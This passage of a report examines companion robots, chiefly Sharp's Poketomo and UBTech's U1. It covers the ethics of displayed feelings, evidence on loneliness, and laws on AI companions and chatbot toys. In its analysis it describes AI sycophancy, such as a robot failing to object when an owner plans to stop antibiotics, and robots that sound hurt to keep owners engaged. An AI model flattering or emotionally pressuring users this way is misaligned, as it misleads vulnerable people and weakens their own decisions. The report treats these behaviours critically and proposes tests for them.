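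### Poketomo and U1

Sharp's Poketomo is a palm-sized companion robot for adults that looks like a meerkat and runs on GPT-4o mini. The first model was sweet and encouraging, but its owners soon tired of its approval of everything they said, according to Tokyo Weekender. The second model, due in Japan in December 2026, adds a character who calls himself *Oresama*, roughly "my exalted self". He starts out aloof and resists compliments, then softens over weeks of daily conversation.

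UBTech, a Chinese robot maker, takes the opposite approach with U1, a life-sized humanoid with synthetic skin. Infobae reports that the company promises "eternal love". U1 checks its owner's voice and face for signs of stress or tiredness and offers support in response.

| | Second Poketomo | U1 |
|---|---|---|
| Affection at the start | Withheld | Promised |
| Change over time | Warms towards its owner | Adapts to its owner's tastes and routines |
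| Appearance | Small animal | Realistic person, which buyers can have made to resemble someone they know |
| Sensing | Camera in the mouth, microphones | Reads voice and facial expressions |
| Price | ¥49,500 (about $320) plus a monthly fee from ¥495 | About $12,000 to over $145,000 |

Poketomo's rudeness may make it less likely to flatter its owner, but only if it also disagrees with what she says. Suppose she tells it that she'll stop taking her antibiotics because she feels better. A sycophantic robot with a rude persona might reply, "Do what you like, as if I cared." That sounds disagreeable but doesn't challenge her plan. A useful robot would object, whether rudely or kindly. In *The Personality Illusion*, an agreeable persona had little or no effect on how often text-only models gave in to a user's opinion. An arrogant persona may have just as little effect, so Sharp would need to test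 whether the robot gives in as well as how it sounds.

The softening could also undo any benefit. If Poketomo flatters its owner more in the tenth week than in the first, she gets the most flattery when she is most attached to the robot and most likely to believe it. A simple test would be to give the robot the same bad plans in both weeks and count how often it objects. Sharp could let the robot's tone soften over time without letting it object less often.

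Affection probably does feel more earned when a robot doesn't give it freely. Nicobo's moodiness appeals to its owner, and a compliment usually means more from someone who is hard to please. But people earn a friend's affection by how they treat the friend, whereas Sharp has designed Poketomo to soften with continued use. If it warms to considerate and unpleasant owners at the same rate, they feel they have earned its affection when they haven't. The design also gives owners a reason to keep paying the monthly fee, since the robot might become friendlier soon after they quit.

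U1's promise of eternal love also has practical limits, because the robot's battery runs for about four hours and the product depends on the company's continued support. Earlier examples of drift suggest that a software update could change the character too. An owner who spent $12,000 on the robot because of that promise would have good reason to feel betrayed.

UBTech says it will encrypt owners' data and won't use it to train new models. But U1 still has to store records of its owner's habits and routines to adapt to her, and the better it comforts her, the more sensitive those records will become.

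### Whether displayed feeling deceives

In 2002, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people must deceive themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it. If he is right, designers can't provide the benefits of a companion robot without the deception. Those who disagree point out that people enjoy characters they know to be invented. Someone who cries over a novel knows that the heroine doesn't exist, and Nicobo's owner presumably knows that her "third child" is a machine.

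The comparison with novels works well for adults who choose a robot for its character. It works less well when the robot appears to want something from them, because a novel doesn't sound hurt when its reader closes it. An owner may know that Pim has no feelings and still stay up another half hour because it sounded disappointed. The robot's apparent disappointment has influenced her without giving her a false belief, so reminding her that Pim is a machine won't help much.

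It works worst for young children. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early brain development, said in The Independent's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* that young children lack the concepts to understand what an AI companion is. With an ordinary teddy bear, children invent both halves of the conversation, but an AI toy supplies its own half. The Cambridge researcher Goodacre therefore wants toys to make clear that they are computers without feelings, which she calls relational integrity. That would rule out "I'll miss you" but still allow jokes, stories and a funny voice.

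Evidence on loneliness gives some support to both sides. In a trial published in 2013, Hayley Robinson's team studied 40 residents of a retirement home in New Zealand. Some had regular sessions for 12 weeks with Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch but doesn't talk, and they became less lonely than those who did the usual activities. The residents also talked to one another about the seal, so some of the benefit may have come from other people. The trial was small, and it doesn't show whether the residents benefited because they knew Paro was a robot or despite knowing it.

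The evidence for concern comes from chatbots. In a study published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

These findings are compatible because a robot that gives a group something to talk about twice a week is very different from one that is someone's only company. Neither study tested a talking robot at home for months, which is how Sharp and UBTech expect people to use their products.

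### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws concern chatbots, and lawmakers wrote few of them with robots in mind.

The EU AI Act covers machine-based systems in general, whether the software runs in a phone or a robot. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The act also prohibits distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, whether through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting their age, disability or social situation. Amendments in 2026 mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems and left these provisions in place.

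These rules will rarely affect a robot like Poketomo. Nobody mistakes a palm-sized meerkat for a person, so Sharp might not have to disclose anything if it sold the robot in Europe. An owner could wrongly believe that the robot missed her while she was out, but the duty to disclose doesn't cover that. The ban on manipulation could apply to a robot that pressures a lonely person into buying things, but somebody would have to prove significant harm.

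China has addressed dependence more directly, in rules on human-like interaction services that have been in force since July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered products and services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally through text, sound, images or other means, which appears to include talking robots. It required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, which would have ruled out a toy that argues when a child says goodbye. It also barred companies from simulating the relatives of older users, which would matter for U1 because buyers can have it made to resemble someone they know. The final rules may differ in detail.

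New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. According to *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul, operators must direct users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also tell users, at the start and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. The law applies to systems that simulate human relationships, a description that doesn't exclude robots.

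California's equivalent, SB 243, requires providers to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, as O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) explains. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir emotions. A companion robot is meant to do both, so it probably isn't exempt.

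Both states have gone further with toys. On 10 September 2026, California's governor approved SB 867 (GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 867*, 2026). It bans making or selling toys with built-in companion chatbots for children under 16 until 1 January 2031, according to Kantra's *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16* (2026). New York's governor signed a five-year ban on 24 November. The ban takes effect on 22 February 2027, explicitly includes robots and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Anews, *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years over child safety*, 2026).

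The toy industry opposes such bans and would rather study the products' safety. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that an earlier version of the Californian bill had a definition of a toy that could include educational products, and that lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate chatbot toys when the ban expires. The second objection is fair, because a pause is only useful if someone uses it to study how these toys affect children over months.

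New York's ban covers toys for children of 12 and under, so it wouldn't apply to a companion sold to adults, even if a child talks to it every day. Whether a toy is banned also depends on how the state defines an AI companion. According to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*, the term means software designed to mimic an ongoing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations, personalising its replies and asking about the user's feelings. A company might therefore be able to keep selling a talking bear by removing its memory and its questions about feelings. Children would probably become less attached to such a bear, but it could still give them dangerous information, such as where to find knives.
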